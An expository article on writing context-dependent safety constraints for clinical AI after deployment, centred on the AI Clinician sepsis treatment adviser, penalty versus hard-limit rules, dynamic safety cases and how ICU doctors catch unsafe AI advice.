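# Specifying context-dependent safety constraints for AI systems after deployment

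## Why safety limits written in advance leave gaps

Developers usually decide what an AI system must not do before it is deployed. For example, a system that recommends treatments may not exceed a certain dose, and a self-driving car may not cross a solid line. But the hospitals and streets where these systems are used have different rules, people and cases from the ones the developers had in mind. Some limits therefore need a value that depends on the place and the case, and someone has to supply that value once the system is in use. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from medicine, because hospitals write their rules down and record what happens to patients.

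Doctors in intensive care track mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and raise it with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) drew up safety rules for a system that advises on treating sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection). They classed the top vasopressor dose as hazardous for any patient whose mean pressure was already above 95 mmHg. This rule is sensible for most patients, because more of the drug at that point adds to the risk of organ failure, bleeding and stroke.

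In the days after an aneurysm bursts in the brain, the brain's arteries can go into spasm and starve the tissue of blood. Many doctors respond by deliberately raising the patient's blood pressure to force blood through. *Effects of early high-dose vasopressor administration in patients after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* describes one hospital's protocol, which sets a goal of 160 to 180 mmHg for systolic pressure, the peak in each heartbeat. A reading of 170 over 80 gives a mean pressure of about 110. If reaching that pressure takes the top dose, the rule forbids the treatment the patient's doctors have ordered. Festor and colleagues mention this exception. The doctors may be wrong, since O'Leary, Coles and Prisco (2024), in *Pressure for change*, call the evidence for the treatment sparse, but a limit chosen for sepsis is not a sound basis for deciding whether they are.

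The 95 mmHg rule is a *safety constraint*, a limit on what a system may do or recommend in a given state, meant to prevent a named harm. It is also a *development-time constraint* because the developers set it before the system is used at a particular site. The hospital's goal of 160 to 180 is part of its *local protocol*, the rules of care or conduct that one institution or unit has adopted. The spasm and the doctors' decision to treat it with high pressure are *case-specific information*, facts about the patient or task that change what is safe, whether or not the system receives them.

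### A constraint with a place for context

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for good outcomes. Researchers who train treatment systems this way have a standard safety constraint, which assigns a safety cost to each combination of patient state and treatment and requires the expected total cost to stay at or below a fixed ceiling. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this constraint to sepsis treatment. The expected total is an average over all patients who start treatment, so a system can meet the ceiling on average and still exceed it for some of them. The formula also has no term for the hospital, or for anything about the patient outside the recorded state.

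Adding such a term gives

*g*(*s*, *a*, *c*) ≤ *d*

where *s* is the state as the system records it, *a* the action, *c* the context, *g* a measure of the risk and *d* the limit. A developer who settles the constraint in advance picks one context, call it *c*₀, and enforces *g*(*s*, *a*, *c*₀) ≤ *d* for everybody.

That choice can be too loose or too strict, sometimes for the same patient. The hospital with the 160 to 180 goal also keeps systolic pressure under 140 until its doctors have secured the burst aneurysm. Before then, a patient at 150 over 65 has a mean of about 93, so the 95 mmHg rule would allow the top vasopressor dose even though the pressure is already too high under the local protocol. A few days later, with the aneurysm repaired and the arteries in spasm, the same rule is too strict.

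### Four kinds of gap

*The institution's rule differs.* Hospitals disagree, and so do doctors within one hospital. In *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026) interviewed 18 consultants at a single Edinburgh intensive care unit. Twelve used 65 mmHg as their standard blood pressure target and six used something else. Other rules depend more on the unit than on the doctor. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest a preventive treatment of the gut for ventilated patients only in units where antimicrobial resistance is rare.

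Language models can apply one country's medical standards to patients in another. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues tested for this in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). They found 731 points where the US and international editions of a clinical reference work differ, and wrote a patient case for each. Seven of Google's Gemini models followed the international advice 11.1 percentage points less often than the American advice. Some answers used British terms, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, but still applied American criteria. The cases are synthetic, and one of the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the answers, including its own. However, its grades matched those of physicians 89% of the time on a separate set of 200 cases.

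*The population differs.* The review *Management of arterial hypotension in critically Ill children* puts the low end of normal mean arterial pressure in children, in mmHg, at 1.5 times the age in years, plus 40. That is 46 mmHg for a four-year-old, while SCCM recommends 65 mmHg as a first target for adults in septic shock. Guidelines for children can differ from one another by as much as 15 to 30 mmHg. For patients aged 65 and over, SCCM suggests 60 to 65 mmHg.

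*The patient is an exception.* Sixteen of the Edinburgh consultants agreed that people with long-standing high blood pressure may need a higher target. One advised about 55 for a patient with a leaking aortic valve. Yet when MacKay and colleagues studied 66 patients in the unit, none with a neurological diagnosis, 53 had started with a target of 65, and targets hardly varied with age or illness. Doctors who believe in individual targets also seem to fall back on *c*₀, so a machine should be compared with what clinicians do, not what they say in interviews. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *contextual error* for machine output that looks right against the medical record but is wrong because context is missing or misunderstood. In the paper's example, a reminder to book looks like the right advice for a patient who has not followed up a referral to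 a cancer clinic, but the patient lives far away and has no transport.

Medical practice can change after a safety limit is written. Spinal cord injury used to be a standard reason to keep blood pressure high. A 2013 guideline recommended a mean arterial pressure of 85 to 90 mmHg for seven days. A later one, *A Clinical Practice Guideline on the Timing of Surgical Decompression*, loosened this to a floor of 75 to 80 and a ceiling of 90 to 95, for three to seven days. Then a randomised trial of 92 patients, *Early Blood Pressure Targets in Acute Spinal Cord Injury*, found no difference between groups in movement or sensation after six months, but more breathing complications in the high-pressure group. A developer who had written an exception for these patients would now have to question it.

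Blood pressure targets for older patients in septic shock are a similar case. In the OPTPRESS trial, described in the review *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine*, 39.3% of patients aged 65 or over died within 90 days under a target of 80 to 85 mmHg, compared with 28.6% under a target of 65 to 70. The investigators stopped the trial early, which tends to exaggerate a difference, but the result is still evidence against a high target. *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026), a notice from the European intensive care society ESICM, lists pressure targets for older adults among the additions since the 2021 edition. A system built on the older edition lacks these targets, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models often default to superseded advice.

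### What a better rule can cure

A more careful author could close many of these gaps. The rule can include the hospital's own protocol and depend on the patient's age, which is in the record. It can also replace the 95 mmHg ceiling with another value if a diagnosis of arterial spasm has been coded. Careful drafting can't account for later changes in practice, so someone has to notice each new guideline and revise the rule.

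Models can fail to follow a rule even when its text is in their input. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave the models the correct regional edition, adherence on the international cases rose by 18.9 points to an average of 77.0%, but nearly a quarter of the answers still departed from the text.

The harder failures occur when the system lacks a relevant fact. Suppose two patients have the same recorded state *s*, but a dose is safe for one and dangerous for the other because of something outside the record. Any rule that depends only on *s* must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them, however well it is written. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGym* that a shared treatment policy likewise gives the same treatment to patients with identical observed states, even if they respond differently.

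Fluid balance is a real example of this. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that electronic records cannot capture "insensible" fluid losses. A system that relies on these records may advise more fluid for a patient when any doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged. In emergency medicine, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) presents suggestive evidence that doctors deciding whom to admit with stomach or bowel bleeding also have information that the standard risk score lacks.

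However, the line between fixable and unfixable gaps moves. In Edinburgh, all 66 patients had a pressure target in their medical notes, and the bedside nurse knew it in 62 cases. But the pressure readings came from a separate monitoring system, so the evaluators had to collect the targets from the notes and check them with the nurses. A fact can therefore be well known on the ward and still be missing from the data a system receives. Engineers and record-keepers can address this by linking the notes to the monitoring data, but that won't capture what a doctor sees by looking at the patient if nobody has written it down.

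### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the *semantic gap* as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they write in its specification. The intention behind the pressure rule is something like "do not push anyone's pressure to a dangerous height", but the specification is a dose and the number 95.

People leave much out of their instructions because other people fill it in. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Unless someone specifies that walls stand still, a program that builds robot controllers from specifications assumes the worst case, in which walls move and hit the robot, and reports that no controller can meet the requirement.

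Burton and colleagues attribute the gap to three causes and examine each in self-driving cars and in the AI Clinician, a system that advises on sepsis treatment. Festor and colleagues later added safety rules to the AI Clinician.

One cause of these gaps is an open environment. City streets have too many kinds of road users to list, and people will change how they behave once driverless cars are around. In sepsis care, new drugs and bacteria appear, doctors disagree about best practice, and nurses adjust the infusions minute by minute.

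Another source of gaps is the complexity of the system itself. Machine learning lets a system learn from examples what nobody can spell out, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the specification problem. Instead of specifying the right behaviour, engineers must show that the learned behaviour is right, which may be no easier. For example, a vision model may give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian, then only 26% in the next, almost identical frame, where it rates a road sign as most likely.

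The remaining cause is that AI systems take over decisions people used to make. A human driver will break traffic law by crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle when they judge that traffic behind makes stopping more dangerous. If the car decides instead, someone has to write down when breaking the law is safer. Systems that only give advice have the same problem, because a busy clinician may stop questioning the advice.

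Engineers can narrow the gap by restricting the system. Carmakers limit automated driving to certain stretches of highway in good weather, rule out overtaking, keep city vehicles within mapped districts or keep a safety driver on board. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that each restriction removes some of the function people wanted. They describe the sepsis adviser in the same terms, since it takes few inputs, uses a simplified model of decisions and leaves the final decision to a clinician.

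Restricting where a system works and restricting what inputs it receives both make it easier to specify, but only the first reliably makes its task easier. Confining a car to a fenced district keeps it away from difficult situations. Cutting the number of inputs to a hospital system leaves every difficult patient on the ward and removes the information needed to tell them apart. The problem with the waterlogged patient arose from this simplification.

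### Safety cases that change

In industries where failures can kill people, developers justify a system with a *safety case*, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The main safety standard for road vehicles requires one. According to a Health Foundation report quoted by Habli and colleagues, the great merit of a safety case is that it forces people to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken.

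Habli and colleagues argue that a static safety case, which is finished before deployment, cannot work for AI in clinical care. The case relies on a description of the clinical setting, but an adaptive system changes that setting as staff come to rely on it. The specification covers a limited set of vital signs and laboratory results, while the system's intended function is wider and nobody fully understands it. Assurance must also cover the clinician as well as the software, because the outcome depends partly on whether the clinician accepts or rejects the system's advice.

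Habli and colleagues want *dynamic* assurance instead. Hospitals and developers would collect data on how people actually use the system, measure how much clinicians rely on it, and use the results to revise the estimates of risk. They also ask for some agreement before deployment on how much uncertainty is acceptable, and in what context. Burton and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with theirs, add that machine learning could search the operational data for signs that the original safety case was wrong. They also suggest that restrictions on self-driving cars could be loosened step by step as evidence comes in.

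Both papers are more convincing about the gaps in safety limits written in advance than about how to fix them. They argue from examples, and neither measures whether a hospital that revises its safety case harms fewer patients. Burton and colleagues call their own proposals largely aspirational. Regulation also lagged. Abeywickrama and colleagues observed in 2022 that most conventional methods assume requirements are complete and fixed before a system starts work, and that none of the aviation standards they reviewed covered drones that use machine learning. They called for certification that continues while the system runs.

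### Who may loosen a limit

If limits need revision in use, somebody on site needs the power to revise them. The serious objection is that a hospital that can adjust a limit to suit its patients can also loosen it because the alarms are a nuisance, or because someone has picked up the wrong guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested something close to the second case by giving the models the wrong regional edition of a guideline, or a superseded one. All seven did worse than with no guideline. A hospital can steer a model towards its own protocol because the model readily follows supplied text, but for the same reason the wrong text can mislead it.

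The authority to change a limit can itself be limited. In the notation above, a developer can let the hospital choose *c* from an approved set without letting it change *g* or *d*. For example, a hospital might raise the 95 mmHg ceiling for patients with a recorded diagnosis of arterial spasm if a senior doctor signs off, but never past 130. That is the highest mean pressure that doctors aimed for in HIMALAIA, a trial of the treatment, which the German-speaking consensus statement *Acute care of aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* cites. The law can also restrict who may alter a medical system.

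This seems right but incomplete. The outer bound of 130 is also a limit written in advance, and though it is wrong for fewer patients than the old one, it may still be wrong for some. It also wouldn't catch a bad choice within the approved set, such as leaving the spasm setting on when a septic patient takes over the bed. Letting hospitals tighten limits freely and restricting only the loosening would not always be cautious, because a lower ceiling could hold back the pressure that the doctors believe is keeping part of the brain alive in the patient with spasm.

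## A sepsis treatment adviser trained with four fixed safety rules

The 95 mmHg ceiling is one of four safety rules that Festor and colleagues wrote for the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. In 2022 they tested the system against the rules and then retrained it to follow them. They believed this was the first attempt to account for several clinical hazards when training a treatment system by reinforcement learning. The case is still useful because they published the thresholds and how often doctors and the retrained system crossed them.

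### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Doctors agree that patients with sepsis often need fluid and vasopressors, but they disagree about how much to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) presents the AI Clinician, a system developed to answer this question using the records of past patients. Komorowski (2019) describes how it was built in *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*.

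The records come from MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston teaching hospital, and cover 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis. The developers used up to 72 hours of data from around the start of each patient's sepsis and divided it into four-hour windows. Shorter windows would mostly have repeated old values, because staff don't take blood tests every hour, and longer ones would have hidden sudden changes. Each window holds up to 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results, urine output and the drugs the patient received.

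Almost no combination of 48 values occurs twice, so the developers sorted the windows into 750 groups of similar ones, called states. The sorting program places 750 centres among the data and assigns each window to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and reassigns the windows, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. The system then treats all patients in the same state alike.

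The developers also simplified the treatments by giving each of the two drugs five levels (none, or one of four dose ranges), which makes 25 combinations. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination, and ignored moves that occurred fewer than five times. This restricts the system to treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

The system then learns from rewards. A patient who is alive 90 days after admission earns 100 points, and a patient who has died costs 100. The program works backwards from these outcomes to give every treatment in every state a value:

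*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × (average value of the next state)

Here *r* is any immediate reward, and *γ*, which the developers set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. In each state, the system recommends the combination with the highest *Q*.

The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a second database, from other American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' doses happened to match the recommendations. This is encouraging, but doctors and the system may agree more often about patients who are easy to treat.

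Komorowski acknowledges that the states include a score summarising long-term illness but leave out the patient's diagnoses and written history. Text is harder to process than numbers, staff update it less often, and hospitals record it differently. He found that the states captured some of the diagnoses indirectly, because patients with the same disease tend to have similar measurements, but the system never receives the reason for a treatment.

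### Turning hazards into rules

Festor and colleagues assessed the system's safety using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a machine-learning component's safety case while engineers develop the component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Engineers identify the harms the component could contribute to, then turn them into testable safety requirements. They set requirements for the data, train the model and have someone independent verify it. Finally, they install it in the wider system and keep checking that their assumptions hold. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

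Precise requirements for sepsis are hard to write because experts disagree on the right treatment, and no realistic simulator exists for finding the limits without risk to patients. Festor and colleagues therefore used expert opinion and the literature to describe four situations in which a patient probably gets too little or too much of one of the drugs. The table gives pressures in mmHg and counts from 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III.

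| Scenario | Patient's measurements | Treatment labelled unsafe | Times the measurements occurred | Times doctors gave the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL an hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
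| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Fluid above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Doctors use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide, but it was the closest measure in the records. They also acknowledge that no clear threshold separates normal blood pressure from low or high.

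All four rules judge one decision at a time. AMLAS was designed mainly for systems that learn from labelled examples, such as a program that recognises pedestrians, where each answer is right or wrong by itself. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method for reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, and argue that engineers should examine sequences of actions instead. In their example, a delivery vehicle may enter a hazardous zone but must not stay there for more than 20 time steps. Scenario A treats each decision point the same, however long the patient's blood pressure has been low. A time limit would suit low blood pressure better, since an hour at 54 mmHg is less worrying than a day.

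### What the penalty changed

Festor and colleagues retrained the system with the same reward for survival, but subtracted 30 points for every decision in the training records that matched one of the four scenarios. They chose 30 by trial and error and report that a penalty of this size was necessary and sufficient to change the system's advice.

By these rules, doctors made an unsafe decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. (The counts in the table add up to 22,489, perhaps because one decision can break two rules.) The original AI Clinician chose an unsafe treatment at 20,079 points. The retrained one did so at 18,929, or 1.9%, which is 12% fewer than the doctors but only about 6% fewer than the original system. The retrained system also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated.

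These percentages look small partly because the rules don't apply to most decision points. The situations in the table add up to at most 158,028 points where a rule could apply. At those points, the doctors broke a rule roughly 14% of the time and the retrained system roughly 12%.

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy, which is the average total reward it would earn per patient. Their estimates were 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. They conclude that the system became safer without losing much performance. They also point out that the retrained system was bound to score lower because its score includes the penalties. The lower score therefore doesn't show whether fewer patients would survive.

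The values are hard to take literally. If the system still scored survival as 100 and death as −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, and a value of 0 would mean that half die. In the records behind the original system, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days, which would give the doctors a value of about 62.

Nobody had treated patients on the system's advice, so the researchers had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. The methods for this give more weight to patients whose treatment matched what the system would have chosen. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics of the original system, accept that little can be inferred where the system and the doctors disagree. The critics had found that a policy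 of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors. The developers answer that the method then counts only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They deny that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their reply is fair, but in it they concede that a policy can score well because of the patients the method selects.

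### Penalties and hard limits

A penalty lowers the score of an unsafe treatment but leaves it available. Taking *Q* as the value before the penalty, the retrained system still recommends the unsafe treatment whenever

*Q*(*s*, unsafe) − 30 > *Q*(*s*, safe)

With 200 points between survival and death, a 30-point penalty equals a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, if we ignore discounting and later penalties. If the system estimates that the top vasopressor dose raises a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 80%, it will recommend that dose even at a mean pressure of 120. The estimate may rest on a few past patients and be wrong.

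The same penalty can also be too severe. Seven penalised decisions subtract 210 points, more than the difference in score between survival and death. A patient who needs deliberately high pressure for several days and survives can therefore score lower than one who dies without any rule being broken.

Grouping patients into states may cause further violations. One state can include a patient with a mean pressure of 92 and another with 98, and the system recommends the same dose for both. If that is the top dose, it breaks scenario B for only one of them.

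A hard limit removes the unsafe option before the system chooses. For example, a program could delete the top vasopressor range from the list whenever the measured pressure is above 95, regardless of *Q*. Violations of scenario B would then fall to zero. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, because a fixed penalty turns a requirement into something the system can trade away, and finding the right size for the penalty takes a lot of work. In some problems, every size either leaves the requirement unmet or enforces it far more strictly than necessary. The AI Clinician is a simpler kind of model than the neural networks in that paper, but its developers also had to find their 30 points by trial and error.

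Surgical robots provide some evidence that hard limits work better than penalties. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a method that learns the boundary of safe movement and replaces any unsafe movement with a safe one before the robot moves. In tissue-cutting tasks, robots using this method broke the limits much less often than robots trained with penalties, and succeeded at least as often. However, the boundary in a cutting task is mostly geometric, while the right ceiling for a patient's blood pressure depends on what the doctors are trying to achieve.

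The 18,929 remaining violations matter for the same reason. They can't be assumed harmless, because the AI Clinician never receives the medical reasons that would justify an exception. It breaks a rule because its survival estimate outweighs the penalty, or because the patient shares a state with people whose measurements are slightly different. Some of these violations may happen to suit the patient, while others would be overdoses or neglect. The total doesn't separate the two kinds, and a hard limit would prevent both.

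### A patient for whom scenario B is wrong

Suppose a woman has the arterial spasm described earlier, and her doctors are deliberately keeping her blood pressure at 170 over 80, a mean of 110. She then develops pneumonia on the ventilator, which leads to sepsis, and maintaining that pressure takes 0.7 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute. Her mean pressure and her dose are both over the limits in scenario B, so the rule labels her treatment unsafe.

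The AI Clinician receives her blood pressure, her drug doses, her blood results and a score for her level of consciousness. A low score could come from the brain injury or from sedation. The system doesn't receive the scan that shows the spasm, or the doctors' order to raise her pressure. It would probably place her in a state with septic patients whose vasopressor dose is too high, and advise cutting the dose. That is good advice for those patients, but it could reduce the blood supply to part of her brain. Her doctors may well ignore the advice, but then the system doesn't help them in the kind of case that needs care.

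Festor and colleagues list traumatic brain injury as another reason for a high target, and accept that some doctors probably broke the rule knowingly. With a context term *c*, scenario B would become:

*unsafe if the dose is above 0.65 and the mean pressure is above* U(*c*)

For most patients *U*(*c*) stays at 95. For a patient with a current order to raise the pressure, it is the top of the range in that order. Her range goes up to 180 systolic, which with a diastolic pressure of 80 gives a mean limit of about 113. Her present treatment would then satisfy the rule, but the same dose at a mean of 120 would still violate it.

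To apply this rule, the system needs the order, including the range, the start time and the time when a doctor must review it. If the order lapses, the limit goes back to 95. The system also needs confirmation that the surgeons have secured the aneurysm, because until then the local protocol calls for a lower pressure. A diagnosis code is a poor substitute for this information, because hospitals often assign codes after the patient has left, and a code for the haemorrhage wouldn't show whether her doctors had decided to treat the spasm with high pressure.

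To train the system on the new rule, the developers would need to find the same orders for past patients. Otherwise, training would still penalise correct decisions in the old records. The developers could instead apply the new rule only to the trained system's advice, which needs only current data. But the system would still have learned its doses from records in which a case like hers looks like an overdose.

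AMLAS covers this kind of problem by requiring developers to write down the assumptions behind a model and monitor them in use. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers assume that a car will rely on its pedestrian detector only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. Scenario B assumes that nobody wants the patient's pressure to be high. A hospital could similarly check for a pressure order and withhold the advice when it finds one. Festor and colleagues didn't carry out the deployment stage, which includes this monitoring, because they wanted to do more testing on past records first.

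### Were the doctors less safe?

The claim that the AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than doctors depends on whether the doctors' decisions were really unsafe. To examine this, Festor and colleagues trained a separate model to predict when doctors would break each rule. In scenario A, doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated when the patient had less organ failure, had lower blood lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) and was not sedated. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Scenario A accounts for about 70% of the violations in the table, so if they are right, many of the doctors' supposed errors were clinical judgements.

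Scenario B looks different. The doctors who broke this rule tended to be treating sicker patients, and the researchers suspect that some of those patients had needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake. If so, a machine could usefully catch the error.

Dying patients are a further problem, because doctors may deliberately leave low blood pressure untreated once they and the family have agreed to stop active treatment. The developers of the original system tried to exclude these patients by removing anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them at the end of the data and died within the next 24 hours. Komorowski expected this definition to misclassify some patients, though he found it more reliable than the treatment limits recorded in the database. The definition also misses dying patients who never received a vasopressor, and scenario A counts them if their blood pressure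 is low. Festor and colleagues accept that some dying patients remained in the data, and that they would inflate the doctors' error rate and distort what the system learned.

They reply that they had restricted the data as far as they could, so most of the remaining violations should come from time pressure, lack of resources or other things the records don't show. But those other things could include good medical reasons. The developers made this argument themselves in 2019, after critics showed them a patient whose doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues answered that external factors most probably explained the decision and that the patient perhaps didn't belong in the data. Yet Scenario A labels very similar decisions unsafe.

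Another objection is that the choice of scenarios was arbitrary. Festor and colleagues answer that expert clinicians refined the scenarios over several rounds, and that some decisions are obviously dangerous even without agreement on the best treatment. They also repeated the comparison between doctors and the original system using a range of blood pressure thresholds. The system did better in every scenario except C, where the difference was not statistically significant. These repeated comparisons address the concern that the result depends on one cut-off. They don't account for deliberate decisions, because a doctor who wants a mean pressure of 110 breaks the rule whether the threshold is 90 or 100.

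The retrained system's result is weaker evidence than the original's. The researchers penalised four kinds of decision and then counted the same four kinds in the training data. The drop to 18,929 shows that the penalty worked, but it is little evidence about hazards outside the list. Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be independent of development, with test data that the developers haven't seen. The original system had never trained on the four rules, so it gives a fairer comparison with the doctors. It committed 20,079 violations, under 7% fewer than their 21,489.

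Both counts also rely on the states patients reached under their doctors' treatment. If the AI Clinician had chosen the doses from the start, patients would have reached different states, and it might have met the dangerous situations more or less often. Retrospective data can't show which. Festor and colleagues also did not compare patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, and they describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

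### Constrained treatment policies in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems use explicit constraints instead of penalties. Yan and colleagues, whose ceiling on expected safety costs appeared in the previous section, trained a sepsis policy on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. The policy has to keep blood oxygen saturation at 92% or more and urine output at 0.5 mL or more per kg per hour. They also added a "guardian", a program that keeps the policy away from combinations of patient state and treatment that the records don't cover.

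Without the guardian, the safety constraints reduced the number of unsafe states in simulation, but the system almost never agreed with the doctors' treatment and drifted into situations unlike any in the data. With the guardian, agreement rose to 55%, and estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under the doctors. These estimates come from past records, so they have the same weakness as the AI Clinician's policy values. But the experiment shows that a system can appear to satisfy a safety constraint by moving to cases where its predictions are unreliable.

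The limits are still the same for everybody. A urine output of 0.5 mL per kg per hour is a reasonable minimum for most patients, but someone whose kidneys have failed may produce almost no urine whatever the treatment. For these patients, the constraint has the same fault as scenario B. Such patients aren't rare. In the records Komorowski used, from the same database, 8.7% of admissions involved dialysis or a similar treatment within the 72 hours.

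*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) applies the same blood lactate limit, 8.5 mmol/L, to all patients with sepsis. The lactate threshold in the definition of septic shock is 2 mmol/L. The paper justifies 8.5 as a cautious boundary that doesn't restrict the policy too much during training. The second part of that justification concerns ease of training, which would be a strange basis for choosing a particular patient's limit.

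Wang and colleagues take personalisation further. Their benchmark, MedGym, builds a separate simulated patient from each real patient's records, so researchers can compare policies trained for everyone, for a group or for a single person. The degree of personalisation materially affected how well treatment worked. However, each simulation learns from that patient's own history, which someone who has just arrived in intensive care doesn't yet have. The researchers leave open how to tell from clinical information which kind of patient a new arrival is. Their simulations also personalise how a patient responds to treatment, not what the doctors want the treatment to do.

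*Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* does not use a shared threshold. It counts a treatment as harmful if the patient does worse with it than they would have done without it. By this definition, high blood pressure does not harm the woman with spasm if it leaves her better off. But each patient is either treated or not, so nobody observes both outcomes. Researchers have to estimate the missing one from patients with similar records, and in MIMIC-III the patients who look most like her may be people with sepsis who received too much vasopressor.

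## Whether clinicians at the bedside supply the missing context

The doctors treating the woman with arterial spasm know about the spasm, and the AI Clinician only advises, so they can refuse if it recommends cutting her vasopressor. The common answer to missing case-specific information is that a system can manage with few inputs and a general rule because someone who knows the patient decides whether to follow its advice. This works only if the doctor notices that the advice doesn't fit, trusts their own judgement over the machine's, and acts on it. Researchers have tested parts of this with intensive care staff, using simulated patients and old records.

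### Safe and unsafe advice on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin they could examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note with the patient's history, and a screen for the AI's advice. A researcher played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, first unaided, then again after seeing the advice. The researchers asked whether the doctor agreed with the advice and, separately, whether the doctor would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out, because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

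The researchers wrote the advice themselves rather than using a real AI system, with a safe and an unsafe version for each patient. They told the doctors that the supposed system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. For one patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, the unsafe advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one to build some trust.

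The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they could tell the two apart, but about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would still have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, because it also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would probably have refused. Doctors had asked for senior help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so some of these requests may reflect a difficult case rather than doubts about the AI's advice.

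The conditions also favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure and only one patient to consider, and a third of the advice was extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe could make the stopping rate look too high. Advice that is ordinary for most septic patients but wrong for one would be harder to catch. If the AI Clinician suggested lowering the vasopressor for the woman with spasm from 0.7 to 0.5, the change would look like routine weaning, and a tired doctor covering the ward at night might not connect it with the scan.

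In one of the two unsafe cases each doctor saw, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted advice they had just stopped. The nurse's arguments were about the technology and the law, so the experiment doesn't show how doctors respond when a nurse raises a fact about the patient. That case may matter more on a real ward, where the nurse has often spent longer with the patient than the doctor has. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, and the researchers suggest that some tools may be suitable for juniors only when a senior is available.

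### Explanations and influence

An explanation could help if it showed the doctor which facts the system had used, and therefore which it had missed. The screen in the simulation showed four kinds of explanation, including the five measurements that mattered most and the predicted change in mortality. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but found no clear increase for the explanations themselves. Each explanation averaged 94 looks for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. The doctors also didn't go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice, so the advice didn't prompt them to search for facts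 they had overlooked, though they may have remembered what they needed.

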